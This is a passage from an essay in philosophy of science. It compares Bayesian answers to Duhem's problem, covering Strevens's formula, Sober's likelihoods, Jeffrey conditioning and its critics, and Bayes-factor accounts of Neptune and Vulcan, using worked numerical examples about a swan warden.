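Michael Strevens offered a different Bayesian treatment in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He argued that the standard one begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. He also argued that it fails to separate the effect on a theory of refuting the theory and an auxiliary jointly from any other effect the same evidence may have on the theory.

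Strevens illustrates this with an invented case about a scientist called Newstein, and we can build one with the same structure from the wardens' notebook. Suppose one page records a black bird on the north shore and twenty white swans on another lake. Everyone accepts that the page is accurate, but nobody is sure that the black bird was a swan. The page refutes the combination of the theory "all swans are white" and the assumption "the bird on the north shore was a swan". The twenty white swans also support the theory.

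Suppose that the theory and the auxiliary are independent and each start at 0.5, that under the only rival theory one swan in ten is black, and that the black bird only rules out the combination of theory and auxiliary. The refutation alone lowers the theory's probability to 0.33, and the white swans then raise it to 0.80. The page as a whole has made the theory more probable, but it would be odd to credit the refutation, because the increase came entirely from the white swans on the other lake.

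To isolate the effect of the refutation, Strevens asks what we should believe if we learned only that the theory h and the auxiliary a are not both true. He writes Q(h) for the new probability of h. By the definition of conditional probability,

Q(h) = P(h and not-a) / P(not both h and a).

The top line appears because h can now be true only if a is false. It equals P(h)(1 − P(a|h)), where P(a|h) is the probability of the auxiliary if the theory is true. The bottom line is 1 minus the probability that both are true, or 1 − P(a|h)P(h). Therefore

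Q(h) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h)).

With Dorling's priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, and assuming independence, Q(h) is 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.78. The same calculation for the auxiliary gives 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or 0.13. Dorling's own answers were 0.897 for the theory and 0.003 for the auxiliary.

| Combination | Prior | After the refutation alone | After all the evidence |
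|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.783 | 0.897 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.130 | 0.003 |
| Theory false, auxiliary false | 0.04 | 0.087 | 0.100 |

Strevens removes the combination in which the theory and the auxiliary are both true, then scales up the probabilities of the other three so that they add up to 1. Dorling also weighs each of those three by how probable it made the observed acceleration. The acceleration was fifty times less probable if the theory was false and the auxiliary true than on the other two, so that combination is left with almost no probability. The refutation lowers the odds of Newton's theory from 9 to 3.6, but they recover to 8.7 because its rivals could not easily explain the acceleration either.

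The refutation alone can never make a theory more probable, since 1 − P(a|h) cannot be larger than 1 − P(a|h)P(h). When a failed prediction supports a theory, as in the Einstein–de Haas experiment, the support must come from something else in the evidence. Strevens's formula also implies that whichever of the theory and the auxiliary was more probable beforehand loses the smaller proportion of its probability, which agrees with most people's intuition. The formula still requires priors, but it does not require an estimate of how well unknown rivals would explain the evidence, so it avoids the catch-all likelihood that Mayo objected to.

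### Connected assumptions and rescued theories

Strevens's formula also works when the theory and the auxiliary are not independent. Strevens considers this important because a follower of Quine will say that the two belong to one system of beliefs, and that our confidence in one depends on our confidence in the other. Assuming independence therefore denies part of what the holist claims. The assumption may also be false in ordinary cases, since scientists often accept an auxiliary partly because they accept the theory.

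How much this matters depends on the priors. If the theory starts at 0.9 and the auxiliary at 0.6, Q(h) always lies between 0.75 and 0.80, however the truth of one depends on the other. But if both start at 0.6, Q(h) can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.375 if they are independent and 0 if they are always both true or both false, because then refuting the combination refutes both. Assuming independence is therefore fairly harmless when the theory is much better established than the auxiliary, but risky when they are about equally probable.

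Strevens uses the same approach to explain why some ad hoc hypotheses are respectable. Adams and Le Verrier rescued Newton's theory by assuming that there were eight planets instead of seven. This was reasonable if Newton's theory was much more probable than the assumption that there were only seven, because the refutation then counted mainly against that assumption. But if the priors are 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the refutation alone leaves the theory with a probability of 0.13. Any rescue that keeps the theory and replaces the auxiliary can't be more probable than that, so it looks desperate.

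Evidence for a new auxiliary improves the theory's position, but merely inventing one doesn't, because the 0.78 in the earlier example already covers every way in which the old auxiliary could be false. If a theory started with a probability of 0.9, its probability returns to 0.9 if independent tests show that the old auxiliary was false, and falls to 0 if they show that it was true. So Strevens's formula gives a Bayesian the same reason Mayo has to test the auxiliary separately.

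Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly regard resistance to unwelcome evidence as a flaw in reasoning, although an ad hoc hypothesis led to the discovery of Neptune. On Strevens's account, we can't tell whether someone who blames an auxiliary is being stubborn until we know how well supported the theory and the auxiliary were beforehand.

### Which approximation is in dispute?

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman criticised Strevens in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005). They objected to the approximation

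P(h | E) ≈ P(h | not both h and a).

The left side is the theory's probability after all the evidence, and the right side is Strevens's Q(h). They are exactly equal only if E is as probable when the theory is true and the auxiliary false as when the theory is false. Fitelson and Waterman argued that this condition is far stronger than it looks and that it oversimplifies Duhem's problem.

The approximation requires a strong assumption, as we can see by applying it to the auxiliary as well. For the theory, the probability of E in the second row of the table must be an average of its probabilities in the third and fourth rows. For the auxiliary, the probability in the third row must be an average of those in the second and fourth. Both can hold only if all three probabilities are equal. They are equal in some crucial experiments, but in the lunar case one was one-fiftieth of the other two.

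Strevens replied in the same journal that Fitelson and Waterman had misunderstood his approach. The formula for Q(h) gives the exact effect of the refutation, whatever other effects the evidence has. It is an approximation only when used to estimate the evidence's total effect.

In *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine-Duhem Problem* (2007), Fitelson and Waterman wrote that Strevens had still not dealt with their most important worries, and gave him a revised challenge. The approximation can indeed be most misleading when it is used to compare the theory with the auxiliary. With priors of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, Q gives posteriors of 0.13 and 0.78, which seem to count mainly against the theory. Dorling's full calculation gives 0.56 and 0.07, which seem to count mainly against the auxiliary instead.

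Strevens's formula is a good account of what the refutation contributed. But a scientist deciding what to believe needs to use all the evidence, and for that purpose Dorling's calculation is better if its likelihoods are defensible. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024), a paper comparing the two models, also favors Dorling's.

### Can we do without priors?

The philosopher Elliott Sober shares Mayo's dislike of subjective priors but keeps the likelihoods. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, Sober (2004) uses the Law of Likelihood, which holds that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the first makes the evidence more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the evidence favours it. The law compares hypotheses without assigning a probability to either.

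In his main example, a man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis. The auxiliary assumption is about whether the test kit was made by a company in Madison or one in Middleton. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have tuberculosis and 1,000 known not to. The table gives the estimated probability of a positive result.

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
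| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if the kit came from Madison and by 198 to 1 if it came from Middleton. We can therefore draw a conclusion about Newman without knowing which kit he used. But we can't draw one about the kit, because the result very slightly favours Madison if Newman has tuberculosis and favours Middleton by 5 to 2 if he doesn't.

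Sober uses this against epistemological holism, the view that evidence can't bear differently on a hypothesis and on an auxiliary assumption used to test it. Because this is a general claim, one counterexample is enough to refute it. He accepts that holism is right in some cases, but thinks they are rare in science.

The lunar case has a similar pattern if we accept Dorling's likelihoods. The observed acceleration counts against the auxiliary whether or not Newton's theory is true. It counts against Newton's theory if the auxiliary is true, but makes no difference to the theory if the auxiliary is false. So some of the asymmetry Dorling found remains even without his priors of 0.9 and 0.6.

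But Sober would not accept all of Dorling's likelihoods. To say how probable the acceleration is if Newton's theory is false, we have to take a weighted average over every rival theory. Sober thinks there is often no objective way to choose these weights, so the likelihoods have the same problem as the priors. The tuberculosis example avoids this problem because Newman either has the disease or doesn't, and the companies have measured how often the test is positive in each case.

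Sober prefers to compare specific alternatives. Adams and Le Verrier compared Newton's theory assuming seven planets with Newton's theory assuming eight, so they didn't need to know what would happen if Newton's theory were false. This leaves open whether they should have been looking for another planet or another theory. Sober doesn't think philosophers have to answer that question. He points out that nothing in the data on Mercury's orbit showed in advance that the theory was at fault this time.

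### When the instrument is in doubt

Sober also considers a kit whose error rates are only estimates, which Newman's result could change. If the result is a true positive, the Madison company should raise its estimate of the true-positive rate from 997 in 1,000 to 998 in 1,001. If it is a false positive, the company should raise its estimate of the false-positive rate from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,001. Either change is small because the company has already tested 2,000 people. If it had tested only twenty, Newman's result would change the estimates much more.

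Galileo calibrated his telescope in a similar way, on the flags of approaching ships and inscriptions on distant buildings, where he could check what it showed. Sober argues that when Galileo then saw moons around Jupiter, he had strong evidence about Jupiter and little or none about the telescope. Galileo did not need a prior probability for the moons.

But Jupiter is much further away than a ship, and Sober concedes that people at the time could reasonably wonder whether the telescope was equally reliable at that distance. No number of correctly identified ships' flags could establish whether it had the same error rate for the sky. Likelihoods are therefore most useful when the new case resembles the ones used for calibration, and observations that threaten a major theory do not always do so.

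In other cases, likelihoods cannot distinguish a true hypothesis from a distorted instrument. Sober borrows an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which a measuring device indicates that the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Space may be curved and the device undistorted, or space may be flat and a force may be distorting everything, including the device. If both combinations make the reading equally probable, it favours neither. The same problem arises when a voltmeter shows 5.17 volts but may be reading 0.17 volts too high, although a second meter would help in that case.

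Mayo would insist on that second meter. She cites Ronald Giere's observation that scientists usually know far more about their equipment than about what they are using it to study. This knowledge often lets them find a fault without first deciding whether the theory is true, as the OPERA team did when it found the loose cable.

Her account has more difficulty with the months before they found it. A severe test for a fault is one that would probably have detected it if it were there, and nobody can estimate that probability for a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Mayo doesn't have to consider every possible rival to a theory, but she still has to worry about every way an instrument can fail. She could reply that scientists should withhold judgement until they have checked enough of them, but this doesn't tell them how many are enough.

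Strevens's formula is also limited because it leaves out how an unreliable instrument behaves. In the earlier example, the warden's report lowered the probability that all swans are white from 0.9 to 0.08, which agrees with the formula. But that example assumed that an inattentive warden always writes "black". If he does so only one time in twenty, inattention explains the report much less well, and the theory's probability falls below 0.005, while Strevens's formula still gives 0.08.

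Dorling's full calculation does use this information, but somebody has to supply it. For a warden, his colleagues can find out by showing him birds when he is tired or distracted. For an instrument with an unknown fault, they have to guess. (All these calculations also treat it as certain that the report exists and says what it seems to say. Bayesians who doubt even that can use Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for uncertain evidence.)

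Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, suggests that Duhem was wrong to treat auxiliary assumptions as premises that are either true or false. He regards them as tools, which can be more or less reliable. This view suits instruments well. If a thermometer always reads half a degree too high, a doctor can still use it to tell a temperature of 40 degrees from a normal one, but not to detect a difference of a tenth of a degree between two patients measured with different thermometers. Before blaming either the theory or the instrument, scientists therefore need to know how large an error it would take to produce the failed prediction, and whether they have ever tested the instrument for errors of that size.

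## Can a Bayesian be uncertain about the evidence itself?

Conditionalisation makes evidence permanently certain. Suppose the warden's colleagues read his notebook and conditionalise on E, the statement that it records a black swan. The new probability of E is the old P(E | E), which is 1. Let F be something they learn later. Since E is now certain, "E and F" is as probable as F, so P(E | F) = P(E and F)/P(F) = 1. If someone with a magnifying glass then reports a faded "no" in front of "black swan", the colleagues should wonder whether they misread the entry, but conditionalising on the report leaves the probability of E at 1.

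This does little harm as long as people misread notebooks much less often than wardens misidentify birds. But it is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Popper did, that every observation statement could turn out to be false. The warden has a more serious problem, because he starts from a glimpse of a dark, long-necked shape at dusk rather than from a notebook entry. If he conditionalises on "that bird is a black swan", the probability that all swans are white falls to zero and stays there.

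He could claim only that "it looked black to me", which may be true even if the bird is white. But he might be wrong about that too, for instance if he misremembers the impression a moment later. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, imagines a drug that makes people bad at judging how things appear to them. Someone who suspects she has taken it could claim only that "it appeared to look black", but she could doubt that as well. Gallow says that retreating to appearances just moves the problem elsewhere.

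The warden may also be unable to say what he saw. Something about the shape made him think of a swan rather than a goose, but he can't describe it well enough to estimate how often swans and geese look like that.

### A cloth by candlelight

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his example, a man looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. He thinks it is green but admits that it might be blue or, less probably, violet. Before he looked, he gave these colours probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Now he gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, without having become certain of anything.

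Suppose he thinks the cloth has a 0.4 chance of selling tomorrow if it is green or blue and a 0.8 chance if it is violet. Before he looked, the probability of a sale was 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.56. He learned nothing from the glimpse about how well each colour sells, so he can keep the 0.4 and the 0.8 and change only the probabilities of the colours. The probability of a sale is now 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.42.

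To derive the general rule, let B be the statement that experience has made more or less probable, and A any other statement. The laws of probability require that

P_new(A) = P_new(A | B) × P_new(B) + P_new(A | not-B) × P_new(not-B).

Now assume that the experience has not changed the probability of A given B, or of A given not-B. Philosophers call this assumption rigidity. It lets us replace the new conditional probabilities with the old ones:

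P_new(A) = P(A | B) × P_new(B) + P(A | not-B) × P_new(not-B).

This is Jeffrey conditioning. If the experience makes B certain, the second term is zero and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalisation. If there are more than two possibilities, as with the cloth, the rule has one term for each. A set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true is called a partition.

Jeffrey's method of updating on uncertain evidence depends on rigidity, the condition that probabilities conditional on the evidence stay the same. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he points out that even ordinary conditionalisation is right only if rigidity holds and the evidence becomes certain. He dropped the certainty condition and kept rigidity, though Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, notes that Jeffrey did not think rigidity always holds.

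### A glimpse at dusk

The warden can now use his glimpse without pretending to be certain. Let T be the theory that all swans are white, with a prior of 0.9, and B the statement that the bird in front of him is a black swan, with a prior of 0.02. T and B cannot both be true, so P(T | B) is 0. For the same reason, P(T and not-B) equals P(T), so P(T | not-B) is 0.9/0.98, or about 0.918.

Suppose the glimpse raises the probability of B to 0.7. The new probability of the theory is

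0 × 0.7 + 0.918 × 0.3 = 0.28.

The theory has lost most of its probability but can regain it. If the warden sees the bird in better light the next morning and lowers the probability of B to 0.01, the theory's probability returns to 0.91.

### Does it matter which glimpse comes first?

Suppose the warden looks again at dusk, and this second glimpse lowers his probability for B from 0.7 to 0.4. The theory's probability rises to 0.6 × 0.918, or 0.55. If he had moved to 0.4 first and then to 0.7, the theory's probability would have ended at 0.28. When two experiences bear on the same statement, only the last probability assigned to that statement affects the result. Many philosophers think this is a defect, because the order in which someone gathers evidence shouldn't affect what the evidence supports.

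In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field suggested a repair in which an experience supplies the factor by which the odds of B change, instead of B's new probability. The first glimpse raised the odds from 0.02/0.98 to 0.7/0.3, a factor of about 114. The second lowered them to 0.4/0.6, a factor of 2/7. If we apply the factors in the opposite order, the probability of B goes from 0.02 to 0.006 and then to 0.4. It ends at 0.4 either way, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order.

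Daniel Garber soon found a problem with Field's rule. If the warden looks away and then has exactly the same glimpse again, the rule multiplies the odds by 114 a second time, so B rises from 0.7 to 0.996. A few more glances would make him practically certain, although he has learned almost nothing new. Field could answer that the later glances deserve a factor close to 1, since anything that misled the warden the first time would probably mislead him again. But then the factor depends on what the warden has already seen as well as on what the glimpse is like.

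Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's original rule by arguing that swapping the numbers does not swap the experiences. In the swan example, if the warden moves from 0.02 to 0.4, his glimpse multiplies the odds of B by about 33 and is good evidence for a black swan. If he moves from 0.7 to 0.4, his glimpse is evidence against one. The two glimpses can't be the same experience with the same background beliefs, so it is not surprising that the two sequences end differently.

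Lange's defence seems right to me, and later writers have explained order dependence in the same way. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026), which compares belief updating in classical and quantum probability, says the order matters because uncertain evidence has meaning only relative to what someone already believes. The warden's 0.7, for example, combines the glimpse with everything the warden thought beforehand.

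Field's factors are more useful when we want to separate the effect of an observation from what someone already believed. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a reader who is 40 per cent confident of something and finds that a newspaper columnist is 80 per cent confident. They show that if the order in which she reads columnists shouldn't matter, this strongly favours multiplying the odds, which gives 73 per cent, over averaging the two probabilities, which gives 60. In effect, the columnist's opinion plays the same role as a glimpse does in Field's account.

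### What if the light was deceptive?

David Christensen raised a more serious problem in 1992, and Jonathan Weisberg developed it in 2009. Suppose the warden learns, after his glimpse, that the light was deceptive, because a low sun behind mist can make any bird look any colour. He should disregard the glimpse and return to probabilities of 0.02 for the black swan and 0.9 for the theory.

Let L be the statement that the light was deceptive. Before the glimpse, L and B were independent, because the weather has no influence on which bird is on the lake. Rigidity then gives

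P_new(L | B) = P(L | B) = P(L), and likewise P_new(L | not-B) = P(L | not-B) = P(L),

so P_new(L) = 0.7 × P(L) + 0.3 × P(L) = P(L) = P_new(L | B).

L and B are therefore still independent after the glimpse. When the warden learns that the light was deceptive, the probability of a black swan stays at 0.7 and the probability of the theory at 0.28. The same proof works for any number in place of 0.7, including 1, so ordinary conditionalisation on B has the same problem.

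This is also a problem about order, and Lange's defence doesn't help with it. If the warden had known about the light first, he would have ignored the glimpse and stayed at 0.02. Because he learned about it second, he is stuck at 0.7. The glimpse, the discovery and his total information are the same in both cases.

Weisberg concluded that both rules are "inherently anti-holistic". Holists such as Quine think that what an experience supports depends on background beliefs, so losing a background belief should remove the support. A Bayesian could sensibly say that the warden must consider the light before choosing 0.7, but this only affects the number he starts with. The proof shows that he can't correct that number afterwards by learning about the light.

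### Adding the light to the calculation

The main reply is that the warden chose the wrong partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule where rigidity clearly fails, and that later discoveries can undo an update if we choose a suitable partition. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also says the solution is to use the proper partition.

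A suitable partition for the warden includes the light as well as the bird. Suppose the light is deceptive on one evening in twenty. In good light, he has the impression of a black swan exactly when there is one. In deceptive light, he has that impression one time in six, whatever the bird is. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| Combination | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse | After learning that the light was deceptive |
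|---|---|---|---|
| Black swan, good light | 0.019 | 0.695 | 0 |
| Black swan, deceptive light | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Another bird, good light | 0.931 | 0 | 0 |
| Another bird, deceptive light | 0.049 | 0.299 | 0.98 |

The glimpse raises the probability of a black swan to 0.70, as before. It also raises the probability that the light was deceptive from 0.05 to 0.30, because black swans are so rare. When the warden learns that the light was deceptive, the probability of a black swan returns to 0.02 and that of the theory to 0.9.

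The table also shows why the earlier calculation went wrong. The probability of deceptive light, given that the bird was not a black swan, was 0.05 before the glimpse and 1 after it, because another bird would have looked like a black swan only in deceptive light. Rigidity therefore fails for the partition into "black swan" and "not a black swan", so the warden should not have used Jeffrey's rule on it.

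I think this answers the formal objection but creates another problem. The glimpse gave the warden only a feeling that the bird was probably a black swan. To get four separate numbers from it, he had to treat his impression as certain and estimate how often he would have it in each kind of light. He has gone back to conditionalising on how the bird looked, which Jeffrey's rule was supposed to make unnecessary. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* similarly concludes that Weisberg's example fails, but that this makes the questions of order and of where the inputs come from more pressing.

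The warden also has to include each possible fault before he looks. Ten faults, each present or absent, would give him 2,048 combinations to consider once he includes the bird. He still could not respond properly to a fault he hadn't thought of.

The philosopher Brian Miller replies to Weisberg differently. He argues that conditionalisation is only one part of a Bayesian account of perceptual learning and that the other part need not keep the light and the colour independent. This avoids the proof, but the other part must then explain much of perceptual learning.

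Gallow tries to supply a rule for learning from observations that may be mistaken. In his example, Sabeen sees what looks like a red cube. She had thought it equally likely to be red or green, and was 90 per cent sure that the lighting was normal rather than a trick. Under Gallow's rule, she has learned that the cube is red if the lighting is normal, but nothing about the cube if it is a trick. She keeps her old probabilities for the lighting, so the probability that the cube is red becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. If she then discovers that the lighting was a trick, the probability returns to 0.5.

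A bookmaker could exploit Sabeen if she conditionalised on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" when the cube looked red. Doing so would lower her probability of normal lighting from 9/10 to 9/11, and so would conditionalising on the corresponding statement if the cube looked green. The bookmaker could sell her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, wait for her to look at the cube, and buy the bet back for $90, making $9 whatever colour she saw.

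Gallow's simple rule works less well for the warden, who was 95 per cent sure the light was good. It would raise his probability of a black swan from 0.02 to about 0.95, compared with 0.70 in the table. The figure is higher because, under the simple rule, a surprising sight never counts as a reason to suspect the light. Gallow recognises this limitation, and that the order of experiences can affect the result, so he sets out to extend the rule. To deal with order, he has people keep their original probabilities and a record of all their evidence, and recalculate from the beginning each time.

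In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) questions rigidity even when the evidence is certain. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and we have bet that all three will land heads. We then learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. If we learn this from a sign that only rules out both of their coins landing tails, the probability of winning rises from 1/8 to 1/6. If we instead see one of their two coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, the other coin and Cleo's each still have an even chance of heads, so the probability of winning is 1/4. Yablo proposes generalising Bayes' rule so that an experience can change our opinion about *how* a statement came to be true as well as whether it is true.

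An orthodox Bayesian would include how we learned about the coins in the evidence, and would also get 1/4. Yablo accepts that there is "nothing definitively wrong" with this. He objects that people may register such circumstances without being aware of them, so a rule that requires a full description of them is little use to someone trying to manage their own beliefs. The warden, for example, can't say what made the dark shape look like a swan. But then nobody can easily check whether he has responded sensibly to his experience.

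### Where does the 0.7 come from?

Jeffrey's rule determines how to adjust other beliefs once the glimpse has raised the probability of a black swan to 0.7, but not whether that probability should be 0.7 or 0.2. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* illustrates the gap with someone who looks at tea leaves and becomes convinced that the stock market will soon collapse. This is irrational if nothing in his earlier beliefs connected tea leaves with the market. But if he gives a collapse a probability of 0.7 and adjusts his other beliefs accordingly, he has followed Jeffrey's rule correctly.

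*Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin, 2019) shows that a series of uncertain observations, none of them misleading, can make somebody who follows the rule nearly certain of a falsehood. The earlier swan example shows how this might happen. The observer started with even odds between the theory that all swans are white and the alternative that one in ten is black, and seeing fifty white swans clearly raised the theory's probability to 0.995. If the observer instead sees fifty white swans in poor light and each time ends up 90 per cent sure that the bird is white, the theory's probability falls to 0.13, even though the observer favours the right colour every time.

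The reason is that the observer already thought the first bird was 95 per cent likely to be white before seeing it. By ending at 90 per cent, the observer treats the glimpse as slight evidence that the bird is black, and does the same with every later bird. The mistake is to judge each bird only by how it looked and ignore how common white swans are.

Field's version makes this mistake easier to avoid, because the observer has to ask what the glimpse adds. It also suggests checking the warden's 0.7 by testing him on known birds at dusk. If he gets this sort of impression from 80 per cent of black swans and 0.7 per cent of other birds, the factor is 0.8/0.007, or about 114, which raises a prior of 0.02 to 0.7.

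This works only if the warden can recognise "this sort of impression" when he has it again. If he can, he could have conditionalised on having had it and used the error rates in the ordinary way. Jeffrey's rule is most useful when the warden can't, but then we have to trust that his number is a reasonable response to what he saw. Jeffrey accepted this. According to Bradley, Jeffrey's "radical probabilism" denies that learning has to begin from an unbiased starting point or end in certainty about anything.

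### Popper's decisions and Jeffrey's numbers

Popper's account requires scientists to accept basic statements, but their acceptance does not follow logically from what they experience. Jeffrey's rule requires a new probability for the evidence, which the rule itself does not supply. In both accounts, experience causes a change of mind, and the theory of method covers only what happens next. A Bayesian who criticises Popper for letting scientists' decisions determine whether a theory is rejected should therefore admit a similar gap in Jeffrey's account.

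But Popper and Jeffrey treat doubt differently. Popper's scientists either accept "there is a black swan on the north shore" or they do not. Once they accept it, modus tollens refutes the theory, however hesitant they were. Jeffrey's rule takes the warden's remaining doubt about the bird into account, so the theory's probability falls to 0.28 instead of zero. This seems to me an advantage, since a glimpse of a bird at dusk shouldn't count against the theory as much as a bird in a cage.

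Popper gives a better account of how to obtain the input. He requires a statement that other people can test, and if they disagree about it, they have to keep testing. Jeffrey's input is one person's probability. If a second warden had the same view of the lake and gave the black swan a probability of 0.2, both wardens would be following Jeffrey's rule, and neither would have to catch the bird. They could still decide to, and a Bayesian can explain why it would be worthwhile, but Popper makes further testing part of the method.

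Popper's decisions are also easier to withdraw than a Bayesian update. If the wardens find out that the light was deceptive, they can stop accepting the basic statement, and the refutation that depended on it lapses, even if they hadn't thought of the light beforehand. A Bayesian who has only his current probabilities can't do this, because he can't tell from 0.28 how much the glimpse lowered the theory's probability. He would need to have kept his old probabilities and a list of what changed them, so that he could remove the glimpse and recalculate. He could use Bayes' theorem to recalculate, but he would have to decide without it to remove the glimpse.

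## Is falsification a special case of Bayesian reasoning?

Some Bayesians think that whatever is sound in Popper follows from Bayes' theorem. In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Popper's idea as the view that theories can be "definitely falsified, but never definitely confirmed", and calls it a special case of the Bayesian rules.

If a theory T firmly predicts X, the probability of not-X given T is close to zero, so a failed prediction divides the theory's odds by a large number. A successful prediction multiplies them by at most 1/P(X | not-T), which is often small because rival theories may also predict X. A theorist can decide how firmly to predict X but can't control what the rivals predict. For example, Newton's theory passed its tests for two centuries, but Einstein's would have passed nearly all of them too.

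### What a failed prediction costs

In another of Arbital's dialogues, Grek, an early physicist, is 95 per cent sure that a rock will fall when her friend Thag lets go of it. Thag's theory is that rocks do what they want. He can explain the rock falling, rising or doing something else equally well, so he has to give each outcome a probability of one third. Later he predicts, with 90 per cent confidence, that the rock will turn blue. The table compares these predictions with Yudkowsky's example of an event that has a probability of one in a million if a theory is true and one in a hundred if it is false.

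| Prediction | Probability if the theory is true | Probability on the rivals | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock will fall | 0.95 | 0.33 | 2.9 | 13 |
| The rock will turn blue | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 10 |
| Yudkowsky's event won't happen | 0.999999 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 10,000 |

The rules of probability don't make failed predictions count for more than successful ones. Yudkowsky concludes that falsification is much stronger than confirmation, which is true of his own example and of the falling rock. But a rock that turned blue would help Thag's theory more than an ordinary one hurts it. Failures usually do count for more when rival theories make the same prediction, which is common because serious theories agree about most things.

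For every prediction, a theory's prior probability equals the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is. With a prior of 0.5, Grek's theory rises to 0.74 if the rock falls and drops to 0.07 if it doesn't. The overall probability that the rock falls is 0.64, and 0.64 × 0.74 + 0.36 × 0.07 is 0.5, apart from rounding. So nobody can count both a falling rock and a rising one as support for the same theory.

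Yudkowsky sees this as the Bayesian form of Popper's demand for falsifiability. It fits Popper's complaint, which Arbital quotes, that Freud's psychoanalytic theory could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as one who dies saving it. If the theory makes both acts equally probable, observing one instead of the other can't support it.

This explains why refutation works, but it accounts for less of Popper's view than it seems to. Yudkowsky accepts that no fallible report can reduce a theory's probability to zero. Modus tollens is therefore only the limit that Bayesian calculations approach as reports become more reliable.

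But for Popper, falsifying a theory also involves deciding to reject it. Bayes' theorem gives only a probability, and scientists must still decide whether 0.003 is low enough to stop using the theory or whether to run another test first. Popper's rules about reproducible effects and stray reports concern such decisions. A Bayesian could try to derive these rules by weighing the cost of a test against the value of what it may reveal, but would then need to know what scientists value as well as what they believe. Popper's method is therefore not a special case of Bayes' theorem, although the logic of falsification is.

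### Eliminating Vulcan

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, tries to include rejection in the Bayesian account as well. He proposes that scientists falsify a theory when the data are so much less probable under it than under a rival that its posterior probability becomes negligible.

Most theories contain something adjustable, such as the mass of an undiscovered planet. To find the probability of data D on such a model M, a Bayesian averages over every value of the adjustable quantity θ, giving each value the weight it had before the data came in:

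P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is a Bayes factor, which multiplies the odds just as an ordinary likelihood ratio does.

Costa first applies this to Uranus. One hypothesis is that there is no further planet, so the differences between the observed and calculated positions are random errors. The other is that an unknown planet produces a particular pattern of differences, though nobody knows how large they should be. The Bayes factor in favour of the planet is

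(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ z² λ/(1 + λ)].

Here z measures, in standard deviations, how strongly the differences follow the pattern, and λ measures how wide a range of sizes the planetary hypothesis allows, relative to the precision of the data. The first factor lowers the Bayes factor because the planet's size is adjustable, and the second raises it according to how well the data fit the pattern. Suppose λ is 100. If z is 2, the data are about seven times as probable given a planet of the best-fitting size as they are given no planet, but the Bayes factor is only 0.7, which slightly favours no planet. If z is 5, the Bayes factor is about 24,000.

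This explains why astronomers were right to think that something was pulling on Uranus. But both hypotheses assume Newton's law, so the calculation can't show that astronomers were right to keep the law. The discovery of Neptune was better evidence for that. A planet that could have been anywhere on a circle around the sky had about a 1 in 180 chance of being within a degree of the predicted place. But as Arbital points out, some unknown theory might have predicted the same position, and the discovery would not favour Newton's theory over that one.

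Costa's second case is Mercury. He takes the unexplained advance of its orbit to be 43 seconds of arc per century, with an uncertainty of half a second. General relativity predicts 43 seconds with no adjustable parameters. Le Verrier's proposed planet Vulcan could fit the figure equally well, but Newton's theory didn't fix its mass and orbit in advance. Costa therefore assigns Vulcan's possible effect a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds.

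When we average over this curve, the observed advance is about 400 times as probable on general relativity as on Newton's theory with Vulcan. Vulcan could also have explained an advance of 10 or 30 seconds, so the observed 43 supports it less. Costa calls his standard deviation of 20 seconds generous to Vulcan, but 43 would be even more generous. It would reduce the ratio to 142, the lowest that any width of such a curve gives.

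Astronomers also searched for Vulcan without finding it. Costa treats the failed searches as a measurement of Vulcan's effect, with a result of zero and an uncertainty of 5 seconds. The table gives the ratio in favour of general relativity under this and other assumptions.

| Assumption about Vulcan | Ratio in favour of general relativity |
|---|---|
| Its effect is exactly 43 seconds | 1 |
| Its effect has a standard deviation of 43 seconds | 142 |
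| Its effect has a standard deviation of 20 seconds | 400 |
| The same, after the failed searches | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same, but with 1 chance in 1,000 that the searches were worthless | 400,000 |

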